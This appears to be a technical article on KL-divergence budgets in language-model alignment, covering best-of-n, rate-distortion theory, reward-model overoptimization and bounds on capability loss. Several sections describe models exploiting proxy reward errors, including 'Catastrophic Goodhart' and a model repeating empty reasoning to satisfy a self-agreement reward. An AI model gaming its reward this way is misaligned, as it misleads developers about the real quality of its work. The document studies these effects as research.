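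The proof assumes that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of separate scores for each token. Neither is true of a real language model. The required n also grows exponentially with length. The earlier example of 10 nats over a 200-token answer would take about 22,000 draws. But the conclusion seems to hold in more cases than the proof covers. When Yang and colleagues generated random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the optimum for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, the divergence stayed below 0.5 nats.

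Best-of-n therefore uses little divergence for the reward it gains, but it requires a lot of computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed nearly 10,000 answers per query to approach the limit at the high end, a number they consider impractical for deployment.

### Shannon's rate-distortion function

The frontier between output quality and divergence in nats resembles an older result in information theory. In 1959 Claude Shannon studied how briefly a sender can describe a message if the receiver tolerates some errors. For a long series of fair coin flips, an exact description needs one bit per flip, or ln 2 = 0.693 nats. If the receiver accepts errors in 11 percent of the flips, half a bit per flip is enough. If the receiver accepts errors in half of them, the sender doesn't need to send anything, because the receiver can guess.

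In general, let x be a symbol from the source and y the receiver's reproduction of it. A distortion function d(x, y) scores how bad y is as a substitute for x. The rate is the mutual information between x and y, which measures how much y reveals about x:

I(X; Y) = average over x of KL(π(y | x) || π̄(y))

Here π(y | x) is the distribution of reproductions for a given x, and π̄(y) is its average over all x. The rate is zero if the reproduction does not depend on the source. Shannon's rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest rate at which the average distortion can be D or less. For long messages, a code can get as close to this rate as desired, but no code can go below it without exceeding an average distortion of D.

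The terms translate to language models as follows:

| Rate-distortion theory | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Source symbol x | Prompt |
| Reproduction y | Answer |
| Rule for choosing y given x | Steered model |
| Distortion | Reward shortfall: the best reward available for the prompt minus the reward of the answer |
| Rate | Mutual information between prompts and answers |
| Price of a nat | Penalty strength λ |

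A model that gives the same reply to every prompt has a rate of zero and usually a large shortfall. To score better, it has to take account of the prompt, which raises the rate. The optimal rule has the familiar tilted form, π̄(y) × exp(R(x, y)/λ) / Z(x), except that it tilts the model's own average output, π̄, instead of a fixed reference distribution.

That difference decides whether a divergence budget is a rate. Suppose that the reference distribution ref(y) is the same for every prompt. Multiply and divide the ratio π(y | x)/ref(y) by π̄(y), take the logarithm, and average over prompts and answers. The result is

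average KL(π(y | x) || ref(y)) = I(X; Y) + KL(π̄(y) || ref(y))

The average divergence is the mutual information between prompt and output, plus a mismatch between the model's average output and the reference. Suppose half the prompts are harmless and half are dangerous. A steered model refuses 10 percent of the harmless ones and 90 percent of the dangerous ones, while the reference refuses 10 percent of both. The average divergence is 0.879 nats. Of this, 0.368 nats are mutual information, which comes from treating the two kinds of prompt differently. The other 0.511 nats come from refusing 50 percent of prompts overall instead of 10 percent.

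Since the mismatch is never negative, the rate-distortion function is a lower bound on the divergence needed to reach a given reward. The two problems coincide only when the reference equals the optimal model's average output.

### When the reference depends on the prompt

The reference in RLHF is itself a language model whose answers depend on the prompt, so the decomposition above no longer applies, and mutual information can be larger or smaller than the divergence. For example, a reference model might refuse 10 percent of harmless prompts and 90 percent of dangerous ones. If steering changes nothing, the divergence is zero, but the mutual information between prompts and answers is 0.368 nats. If steering makes the model refuse everything, the mutual information falls to zero and the divergence rises to 1.20 nats.

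Conditioning on the prompt does not restore the connection to rate-distortion theory. If the steered model receives extra input that the reference model lacks, such as a user's stated preferences, the average divergence equals the information the answer provides about that input, given the prompt, plus a mismatch term. An ordinary safety intervention adds no such input, so the information term is zero and the mismatch term is the entire divergence.

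A looser analogy with communication still holds. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the prompt and the same 16 answers sampled from the reference model, but only the sender knows the rewards. The sender can identify the best answer by transmitting its number, which takes ln 16 = 2.77 nats. The divergence of best-of-16 is at most 1.84 nats, and for larger n the formula for best-of-n stays within one nat of ln n. In this sense, K reflects how much information the reward must add to what the reference model already supplies.

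Some papers make stronger claims. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) starts from the penalized objective but optimizes the reference distribution, which it calls a prior, together with the model. If the prior cannot depend on the prompt, the best prior is the model's average output, the penalty becomes mutual information, and the problem is equivalent to rate-distortion. This part is correct. The paper then leaves the prior open and recovers eight published training methods, including DPO, by choosing a suitable prior for each.

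The prior that yields DPO is the usual reference model, which depends on the prompt. Some of the other priors also depend on the model being trained. The mutual-information result covers none of these cases. If the prior could depend on the prompt and training optimized it freely, the best prior would be a copy of the steered model and the penalty would vanish. Tutunov and colleagues report no experiments. They show that eight loss functions share an algebraic form, but this doesn't imply that the eight methods solve a rate-distortion problem.

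*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies information theory to a different part of the process, the human feedback. It treats the people who give feedback as a channel with limited capacity. They compress what they want into a judgment, then express the judgment as a rating or label. If they might want any of M clearly different things, and the feedback on each case carries at most C nats, then a learner must guess wrong at least a fraction 1 − (C + ln 2)/ln M of the time. With M = 1,000 and C = 2, that is 61 percent. Collecting labels on more cases does not lower this minimum error rate, but feedback that carries more information about each case does.

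This capacity limits what developers can learn about people's wishes, whereas a divergence budget limits how far they can move the model. The KL divergence in Cao's analysis is between distributions over model parameters, and very different parameters can produce the same answers. The paper is relevant to whether the reward is right, which affects how large a budget is worth using, but it gives no way to convert nats of output divergence into any other quantity.

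The rate-distortion picture fits the fields that first used it to model behaviour better than it fits language models. Economists who study "rational inattention" assume that it takes effort for people to get information about their circumstances, and they commonly measure that effort as the mutual information between the circumstances and the action. Cao cites related work in cognitive science, from Herbert Simon's 1955 account of bounded rationality to Lai and Gershman's 2021 treatment of choosing actions as a form of compression. In such models, people who ignore their circumstances fall back on the same habit in all of them, so a prompt-independent reference is a natural choice. A language model's default is already a detailed response to the prompt, and only departures from that default count against the divergence budget.

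### Reward and divergence without capability

Even the exact frontier relates only reward and divergence, and neither measures the alignment tax. The tilted distribution, the square-root bound and the exact gain are all computed without capability scores. Using capability as the reward would give the highest capability attainable within K nats, not the capability lost to a safety intervention. Given capability scores for the reference model's answers, the covariance formula can predict a score for the tilted distribution, but trained models are often far from that distribution.

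The two interventions described earlier moved an exam score 40 points in opposite directions at the same reverse KL. If both also gained the same safety reward for the same number of extra nats, they would fall on the same point in a plot of reward against divergence.

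## Choosing the size of the budget

A larger divergence budget never lowers the best attainable reward. But a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so its score is only a proxy for what developers want. Beyond some divergence, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

A budget can stop an intervention from exploiting errors in the reward, and it can preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure. These two purposes may call for budgets of different sizes, and most of the published evidence on size concerns the first.

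### The rise and fall of the true reward

Tracking the true reward would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

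One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the answer with the highest score from a small proxy was "A sponge". With 100 draws, it was an answer about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). With 30,000 draws, it was an answer about potholes. The gold model scored that answer above the sponge, so the gold model is itself a rough substitute for a human judge.

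Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors that inflate the score. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any rise in the proxy score is real. Such errors shrink the gain in true reward but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping.

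They fitted the gold score with two formulas in d, the square root of the reverse KL:

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. The αd term grows with the square root of the divergence, like the bound on reward gains, and the β term describes the damage. For best-of-n, the slope α − 2βd is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve runs as follows:

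| Number of draws (n) | Reverse KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |

The gain peaks at 4 nats, but the first nat gives three quarters of it. For any α and β, halving d from its value at the peak keeps 75 percent of the peak gain. A developer who suspects that divergence damages other abilities can therefore stop well short of the peak and lose little reward.

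For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is much more sensitive to the coefficients. Raising α/β from 2.5 to 3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 55 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the formula then predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had smaller β, so they tolerated more optimization. Proxies that had learned from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. This comparison covers only two sizes, but it suggests that the right budget depends more on the reward model than on the model being steered.

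The best budget also depends on the method. Reinforcement learning needed far more nats than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it. The rise and fall seems to be general, though. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it for DPO and two related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the true score. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. When the penalty was weak, most models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

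### What a KL penalty adds

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold score against KL, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at a lower KL, much like stopping the training early. The team warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they ran their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty.

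If the finding holds more widely, the penalty is one way to enforce a budget, but it is no better than other ways at separating real gains from false ones. The developer still has to know where on the curve to stop.

### More comparisons support a larger budget

Gao and colleagues found that proxies with more training data tolerated more optimization, but they found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. They imagine a large pool of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer in the pool is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better, and the reference model chooses among relevant answers without regard to their rewards.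 Any steered model within K nats of it then satisfies

gain in average true reward ≤ σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K is the familiar square-root bound, and the part with M comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best the developer can pick the top answer among the 2pM, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution averages at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

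If M is 100,000 and p is 0.01, then ln(1 + 2pM) is 7.6 nats, and no budget can raise the true reward by more than 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise these figures to 9.9 nats and 4.4σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

This rule is hard to apply because it depends on p, which represents how far comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylized quantity and don't estimate it. If p were 0.001 in the example, the limit would be 5.3 nats instead of 7.6. The rule is therefore more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting the first one. With ten times the data, the budget can rise by about 2.3 nats, as long as p stays the same and 2pM is large.

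Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a proxy whose guaranteed gain grows with the budget only until the budget reaches ln(p√(2M)), which is 1.5 nats in the example. The theory doesn't settle whether extra divergence helps between 1.5 and 7.6 nats. The construction also doesn't reproduce the fall that Gao and colleagues saw, because its proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so a larger budget brings no benefit but does no harm.

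Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy on 128 new prompts, for n up to 8,192. A linear fit of this peak score against √(ln M) had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99, or 0.95 to 0.96 when they added noise that flipped about a third of the labels. Replacing best-of-n with the tilted distribution made almost no difference.

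The formula fits well, but the data don't favour it over similar formulas as clearly as the percentages suggest. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, ln M explained 99.0 percent without the square root and 99.2 percent with it. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, statistical tests favoured the square root. More importantly, the fit is to the height of the peak, and Aouad and colleagues did not test whether the divergence at the peak grows like ln(pM), which a developer would need to know to set K.

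### Heavy-tailed reward errors

These results assume that extreme rewards are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a proxy reward equal to the true value plus an error, and asks what happens when its distribution under the reference model is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. In that case, for any target reward, however high, and any budget, however small, some steered model reaches the target within the budget.

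To construct such a model, pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average. The cost in nats is roughly

(c/t) × ln((c/t) / (reference probability of exceeding t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. For example, if the reference model exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and the gain is c = 10, then at t = 1,000 the steered model has to exceed the threshold in 1 of every 100 answers, which requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000 it has to exceed the threshold in 1 of every 100,000 answers, which requires 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, e^(−t), the same gain requires about 10 nats at either threshold.

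The steered model in this example behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces an answer with an absurd score. If the true value is not itself heavy-tailed, it can hardly have improved, since the square-root bound limits the gain to 0.024σ at 0.0003 nats. The steered model is closer to the reference model than any useful intervention would be, so a KL budget that permits useful interventions cannot rule it out.

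The theorem shows that these models exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL. A toy model suggests that training under such a cap would sacrifice answer quality to make the errors more extreme. Using a bounded reward removes the danger.

They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found their rewards consistent with light tails. The rewards looked close to normally distributed for the smaller model on random tokens and for the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, on text from a chat model. One plot of Starling's rewards on random tokens was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. Outputting the best one 1 percent of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average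 reward by only about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it doesn't rule out a heavy tail further out.

Overoptimization can occur even when the proxy's error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough makes the true value as high as one likes. Gao and colleagues instead observed the true value fall, so one of these conditions probably fails in practice. Kwa and colleagues suspect it is independence. For example, a proxy might judge excellent answers accurately but make large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores would then go mostly to mediocre answers that the proxy overrates.

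### Reasoning models without a KL penalty

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often check the final answer without a reward model. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. This reward is bounded and leaves much less error to exploit. *DAPO* also drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is "not necessary". The trained model scored 50 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with 30 percent for plain GRPO, but the paper's breakdown of the improvement does not isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

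*SAGE* (2026) makes the stronger argument that the penalty limits learning. The tilted distribution multiplies the reference probabilities, so correct solutions that the reference model almost never produces remain rare unless the penalty is very weak. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, solving it every time requires a budget of ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats, and a budget of 5 nats caps the success rate at about 41 percent.

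GSPO, the algorithm behind Alibaba's Qwen3 models, is a less clear case. Its published formulas contain no KL term, but Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that they omit it "for brevity", and they don't argue against using one.

In 2026, some training methods use a KL penalty and others do not. In addition to Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K3, *DeepTool* (2026) sets the penalty strength to zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the penalty because two GPUs did not have enough memory for the reference model as well. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes GRPO with a KL penalty as the dominant algorithm. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) keeps the penalty in a setting where the reward is easy to game, because the model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers and could achieve this by repeating the same empty reasoning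 every time. The penalty discourages this because the divergence adds up over every token of reasoning that changes.

Some KL penalties limit the size of each training step but don't cap the total distance from the reference model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, the KL term measured distance from a recent snapshot of the model being trained. GRPO's error grew during training on sparse rewards unless the objective included that term.

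### Exploitation and lost abilities

The case for dropping the penalty is strongest where the reward is hard to exploit, because there is then less need for a budget to prevent exploitation. But a budget also helps preserve the model's other abilities, and a reliable reward doesn't ensure that. Even a perfectly accurate mathematics checker can't detect that a model has forgotten chemistry, and *DAPO* evaluated only mathematics. Other work uses divergence specifically to preserve abilities. For example, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) uses forward KL, among other measures, to rehearse what the model already knows.

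The gold-score experiments have the same limitation. A gold reward model rates answers to the prompts in the experiment, so the gold score peaks when exploiting the proxy begins to outweigh real improvement on those prompts. A capability score on other tasks could start falling well before that point, or never fall. A developer who cares about both scores needs a separate limit for each, with the capability limit based on capability data, and should apply the smaller one.

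## Predicting capability loss from divergence

If an intervention's divergence from the reference model is known to be K nats, its effect on capability can be forecast in two ways. A worst-case forecast gives the lowest capability score that any model within K nats of the reference model could have. An expected-case forecast also uses data on how the reward relates to capability to estimate the score the model will have. For the same K, the expected loss can be a tenth of the worst-case loss, or the expected change can be a gain.

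### The lowest accuracy that K permits

Suppose the capability score is accuracy on a benchmark, and sort every answer into right or wrong. By the data processing inequality, merging outcomes like this never increases KL. If the reference model's accuracy is p and the steered model's is q, then

d(q || p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K

where K is the reverse KL per answer, averaged over the benchmark's questions. For a model with 90 percent accuracy, a fall to 50 percent needs 0.51 nats, by the same arithmetic as in the refusal example. If K is below that, accuracy must stay above 50 percent.

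K and p alone can't give a tighter limit, because a steered model can reach this one. For example, if the reference model has a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly, a steered model reaches the limit by lowering the probability of every right answer by one factor and raising the probability of every wrong answer by another.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the same formula to ask when a company could get a vendor's model to reverse a recommendation. If the model favours one option 99 percent of the time, bringing it to an even split takes 1.61 nats of divergence, and at 99.9 percent it takes 2.76. By the same arithmetic, a given limit on divergence allows a smaller drop in a nearly perfect ability than in a less reliable one.

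Pinsker's inequality is simpler but looser. For a score whose highest and lowest values differ by B,

change in score ≤ B × √(K/2)

in either direction. This is the earlier square-root bound with σ = B/2, applied to capability instead of reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) applies it to the gap between a proxy reward and the true one. It holds for changed weights, for selection among answers and for edited prompts, as long as K is the divergence between outputs. Counting the edits to a prompt is not enough.

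For a reference model with 90 percent accuracy, the two limits are:

| Reverse KL (nats) | Lowest accuracy, two-outcome KL | Lowest accuracy, Pinsker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.5% | 82.9% |
| 0.1 | 74.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.51 | 50% | 39.5% |
| 1 | 31.1% | 19.3% |
| 2.30 | 0% | 0% |

At 2.30 nats no guarantee remains, and reward optimization often produces a larger divergence than that on the prompts it targets. However, the relevant K is the divergence on the benchmark's own questions, and it may be much smaller.

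Forward KL gives a limit of the same form with p and q swapped. Under this limit, accuracy can never fall to exactly zero, but at 2.30 nats it can still fall to 5.4 percent. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) uses a condition under which the choice between forward and reverse KL matters less. If no outcome's probability rises or falls by more than a factor of c, each KL is at most c times the other.

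### Long answers

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, restate Pinsker's inequality per token. They study models that learn several tasks in sequence, and they want to limit the damage to an old task when a model trains on a new one:

change in old-task score ≤ B × √(H × (mean KL per token) / 2)

H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. The KL is forward KL, computed on prompts from the old task and on text the old model wrote.

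For a 1,000-token answer with a mean divergence of 0.001 nats per token, the formula gives an upper bound of 71 points on the loss of accuracy. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 points requires a mean of about 0.000005 nats per token, or 0.005 nats over the whole answer. An intervention that produces a divergence of 5 nats per answer exceeds that limit by a factor of 1,000.

The bound is so weak because it must hold even when all the divergence falls on the tokens that determine whether the answer is right.

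### Limits on large ratios

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it is lenient towards answers that become enormously more likely. The chi-squared divergence is stricter, because it averages the ratio itself:

χ² = average over the steered model's answers of (steered probability / reference probability − 1)

The change in any score equals its covariance with this ratio under the reference model. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the ratio's standard deviation is √χ². Therefore

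change in capability ≤ σ_C × √χ²

where σ_C is the standard deviation of the capability score over the reference model's answers. For an accuracy of 90 percent it is 0.3.

A cap on the probability ratio is a stronger condition still. If no answer is more than M times as likely under the steered model as under the original, then the error rate is at most M times the original rate, because it is the sum of the wrong answers' probabilities. The cap also implies that K is at most ln M and χ² is at most M − 1.

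Best-of-n obeys a cap of n, since n draws give any answer at most n chances. This makes it possible to compare all the bounds on one intervention. For best-of-4 and a reference accuracy of 90 percent:

| Bound | Quantity it uses | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | KL of 0.64 nats | 33.6% |
| Two-outcome KL | KL of 0.64 nats | 44.6% |
| Chi-squared | χ² of 1.29 | 56.0% |
| Ratio cap | M = 4 | 60.0% |
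| Exact worst case | The selection rule | 65.6% |

When the reward always favours wrong answers, the selected answer is right only if all four draws are right, and the last row gives the chance of that. The KL bounds allow far larger losses than this method can cause.

The stricter measures are harder to obtain. Sampling can't rule out an answer that exceeds a cap, and caps on single tokens multiply over the length of an answer. If each token can become up to 1 percent more likely, a 500-token answer can become up to about 145 times as likely. Estimates of chi-squared depend heavily on a few rare answers with huge ratios.

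Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a chi-squared bound that can guarantee an improvement. They meant it for a proxy reward and a true reward, but a safety reward and a capability score can take those places. Let ρ be the correlation between the two over the reference model's answers, and suppose it is positive. Then

capability gain / σ_C ≥ (1/ρ) × [safety gain / σ_R − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

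where σ_R is the standard deviation of the reward. With ρ = 0.5, a safety gain of one standard deviation and χ² = 1, capability must rise by at least 0.27 standard deviations. If a clumsier intervention gets the same safety gain with χ² = 4, the bound permits a fall of 1.46.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend chi-squared penalties for training, but their evidence on language models is modest. With each penalty at its best strength, the median true reward was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, a difference of about half the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. Training without a penalty reduced the reward from the starting model's 16.37 to 9.16.

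### Using the correlation between reward and capability

A worst-case bound assumes the intervention is designed to destroy the ability in question. A safety reward has a different purpose, and researchers can use the reference model's own answers to measure how much the reward conflicts with the ability.

The covariance formula that Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove does not require the measured score to be the reward that the intervention optimizes. They use this freedom to compare a proxy reward with the true one, but the second score can equally be correctness. With w = exp(R/λ) as before, the tilted distribution changes capability by

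(w-weighted average capability) − (ordinary average capability)

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question and six are right. A safety reward gives 1 to two of the answers and 0 to the rest, and λ = 0.91, so each rewarded answer has weight 3 and each of the others has weight 1. If one of the rewarded answers is right, the right answers have a combined weight of 8 out of 14, and predicted accuracy falls from 60 to 57.1 percent. If both are right, it rises to 71.4 percent, and if neither is, it falls to 42.9 percent. The reward gain and the KL, 0.134 nats, are the same in all three cases.

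For small budgets the formula simplifies. When λ is large, exp(R/λ) is close to 1 + R/λ, which gives

change in capability ≈ Cov(C, R)/λ and K ≈ σ_R²/(2λ²)

The second equation says that 1/λ ≈ √(2K)/σ_R. Substituting this into the first, and writing the covariance as ρσ_Cσ_R,

change in capability ≈ ρ × σ_C × √(2K)

In the first version of the ten-answer example, ρ is −0.10 and the approximation predicts a fall of 2.6 points, against the exact 2.9.

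If the reference model has 60 percent accuracy on a benchmark, so that σ_C = 0.49, and the budget is K = 0.1 nats, then correlations of −0.1, 0 and +0.1 change accuracy by about −2.2, 0 and +2.2 percentage points. The worst case, a correlation of −1, is a loss of 22 points. For a given benchmark, K determines the largest possible change, and the correlation determines the sign of the actual change and its size as a fraction of that maximum.

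The correlation and σ_C must both be measured across different answers to the same question. Across questions, the two scores may correlate only because easy questions get safer and more accurate answers, which is unrelated to the effect of tilting. For σ_C, the figure of 0.49 assumes the model has a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly. If it has a 90 percent chance on half the questions and 30 percent on the other half, σ_C is 0.39 and every forecast shrinks by a fifth. If it always gets the same 60 percent of questions right, no reweighting can change the score, because its answers to a given question never vary in correctness.

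Sampling error also matters, because the correlations of interest are probably small. With 1,000 independent answers, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.03. At a divergence of 0.1 nats, this corresponds to a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points in the predicted change in accuracy.

A zero correlation between reward and correctness guarantees no change in accuracy only for very small divergence budgets. For example, a reward might score reckless answers −1, balanced ones 0 and overcautious ones 1. If the reference model gives each kind a third of the time and only the balanced ones are correct, reward and correctness are uncorrelated. But tilting with λ = 1, which uses 0.27 nats, lowers accuracy from 33 to 24 percent because it shifts probability towards overcautious answers. The weighted average includes this drop, while the simplified formula predicts no change.

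### The price of holding capability fixed

A developer can also add capability to the objective: maximize the safety reward within the budget, without letting the average capability score fall. The optimum is again a tilted distribution, but for the combined reward R + νC, where ν is the price put on capability. When the budget is small, capability stays constant if the combined reward is uncorrelated with C:

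Cov(R, C) + νσ_C² = 0, so ν = −ρσ_R/σ_C

What remains is the part of the safety reward that capability can't linearly predict, and its variance is σ_R²(1 − ρ²). Tilting by it uses σ_R²(1 − ρ²)/(2λ²) nats and raises the safety reward by σ_R²(1 − ρ²)/λ. Eliminating λ gives

safety gain ≈ σ_R × √(2K(1 − ρ²))

Without the capability constraint the gain is σ_R√(2K). The same safety gain at zero capability change therefore takes 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many nats. For the benchmark with 60 percent accuracy:

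| Correlation | Capability change at 0.1 nats, unconstrained | Nats for the same safety gain with no capability change |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −2.2 points | 0.101 |
| −0.3 | −6.6 points | 0.110 |
| −0.5 | −11.0 points | 0.133 |
| −0.9 | −19.7 points | 0.526 |
| −1 | −21.9 points | Impossible |

In the top row, an extra thousandth of a nat of divergence prevents the loss of 2.2 points of accuracy. Tightening the budget is a far less efficient way to protect capability, because halving the loss in that row would require cutting K to a quarter, which would also halve the safety gain. When the correlation is positive, the constraint has no effect because capability rises anyway.

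Accuracy is hard to constrain directly during training because it usually has no gradient. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a differentiable loss in its place and restricts safety updates so that they leave that loss unchanged to first order.

### When the forecast applies

The reward also needs to be measured on the same prompts as K and the capability score. Luo and colleagues make a similar point about forgetting: divergence on the new task helps predict losses on the old one only when the two sets of prompts are similar.

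Scoring the benchmark answers with the safety reward may show little conflict. The reward might give nearly the same score to every answer to an algebra question. The tilted distribution would then barely change the probabilities of those answers, so the forecast loss would be close to zero. If real training still lowers algebra scores, the loss comes from weight updates for one prompt changing the model's behaviour on others, which the formulas leave out.

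The forecast is also valid only if the steered model reaches the optimum, and PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of it in the earlier comparison. If a trained model is J nats from the tilted distribution, its accuracy can differ from the forecast by up to √(J/2). Nearly optimal reward is not enough to make the forecast safe, because a shortfall of 0.04 at λ = 0.455, which looked harmless before, allows J to be 0.09 nats and the accuracy to be off by 21 percentage points.

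Best-of-n comes much closer to the optimum, so the forecast should be more accurate for it. A developer can also simulate best-of-n directly by grading the answers that the reward selects from an existing sample. Steering vectors don't reweight answers by a reward, so there is no λ to put into the formula.

### Young's geometric theory

Young works with the model's activations instead of its answers, so the theory also covers steering vectors. As before, δ is the shift in activations at one layer, and B is the maximum length of δ that the KL budget allows. A safety direction is a unit vector along which moving the activations increases safety. A capability direction is the direction in which a capability score rises fastest. The safety gain ΔS and the capability change ΔC are the components of δ along these two directions.

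If the angle between the directions is α, the largest safety gain for a given capability change is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α × √(B² − ΔC²)

This frontier is part of an ellipse. At zero capability change it gives a safety gain of B sin α.

With several capabilities, Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that the capability directions span. The safety gain available without changing any capability is B√(1 − τ). Because nats grow with the square of B, a given safety gain at zero capability change takes 1/(1 − τ) times as many nats as it would if capabilities could change. For one capability, τ = cos²α, and this is the earlier result with cos α in place of the correlation.

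The correlation and the angle need not be equal, because the correlation describes the model's answers while the angle describes one layer's activations, and a shift at one layer can produce only some of the possible changes to the output distribution. The angle also depends on the coordinates. Its comparison with divergence in nats is exact only after the change of coordinates mentioned earlier, which makes shifts of equal length produce equal divergence.

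The tax rate has a flaw as a measure of cost, which is that squaring the projection discards its sign. If the intervention spends the whole budget on safety, δ points along the safety direction and capability changes by B cos α:

| Angle α | Tax rate τ | Capability change at maximum safety | Safety gain at zero capability change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +B | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5B | 0.87B |
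| 90° | 0 | 0 | B |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5B | 0.87B |
| 180° | 1 | −B | 0 |

The tax rate is the same at 60° and 120°, but capability rises at 60° and falls at 120°. Under Young's formula, safety and capability rise together when the angle is near zero, and the hard case is an angle near 180°. Young instead describes an angle near zero as the hard case, in which safety comes at a "nearly one-to-one capability cost". The corollary on negative taxes allows for capability improvements that help safety, but the paper's taxonomy of difficulty doesn't account for the sign of the capability change.

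So τ correctly measures the safety gain lost by holding capability fixed, but there is little reason to hold it fixed when it would otherwise improve. Forecasting an alignment tax requires the signed cosine. At 120°, accepting half of the full capability loss gives 96 percent of the maximum safety gain.

### Model width

The theory makes a prediction about model size. A network represents far more features than its activations have dimensions, so unrelated features have to overlap a little. Young assumes that these incidental overlaps are random. The squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, which gives

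τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

Here m′ is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only by accident. The constant τ₀ comes from overlaps in subject matter, such as chemistry knowledge that is useful both for homework and for synthesizing dangerous compounds. With m′ = 100, the second term is 0.024 at a width of 4,096 and 0.012 at twice that width. If m′ grows in proportion to width, the second term stays constant.

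Young proposes plotting the capability loss on each task against model width. If the loss declines as width increases, larger models will solve the problem, and if it levels off, the conflict is intrinsic.

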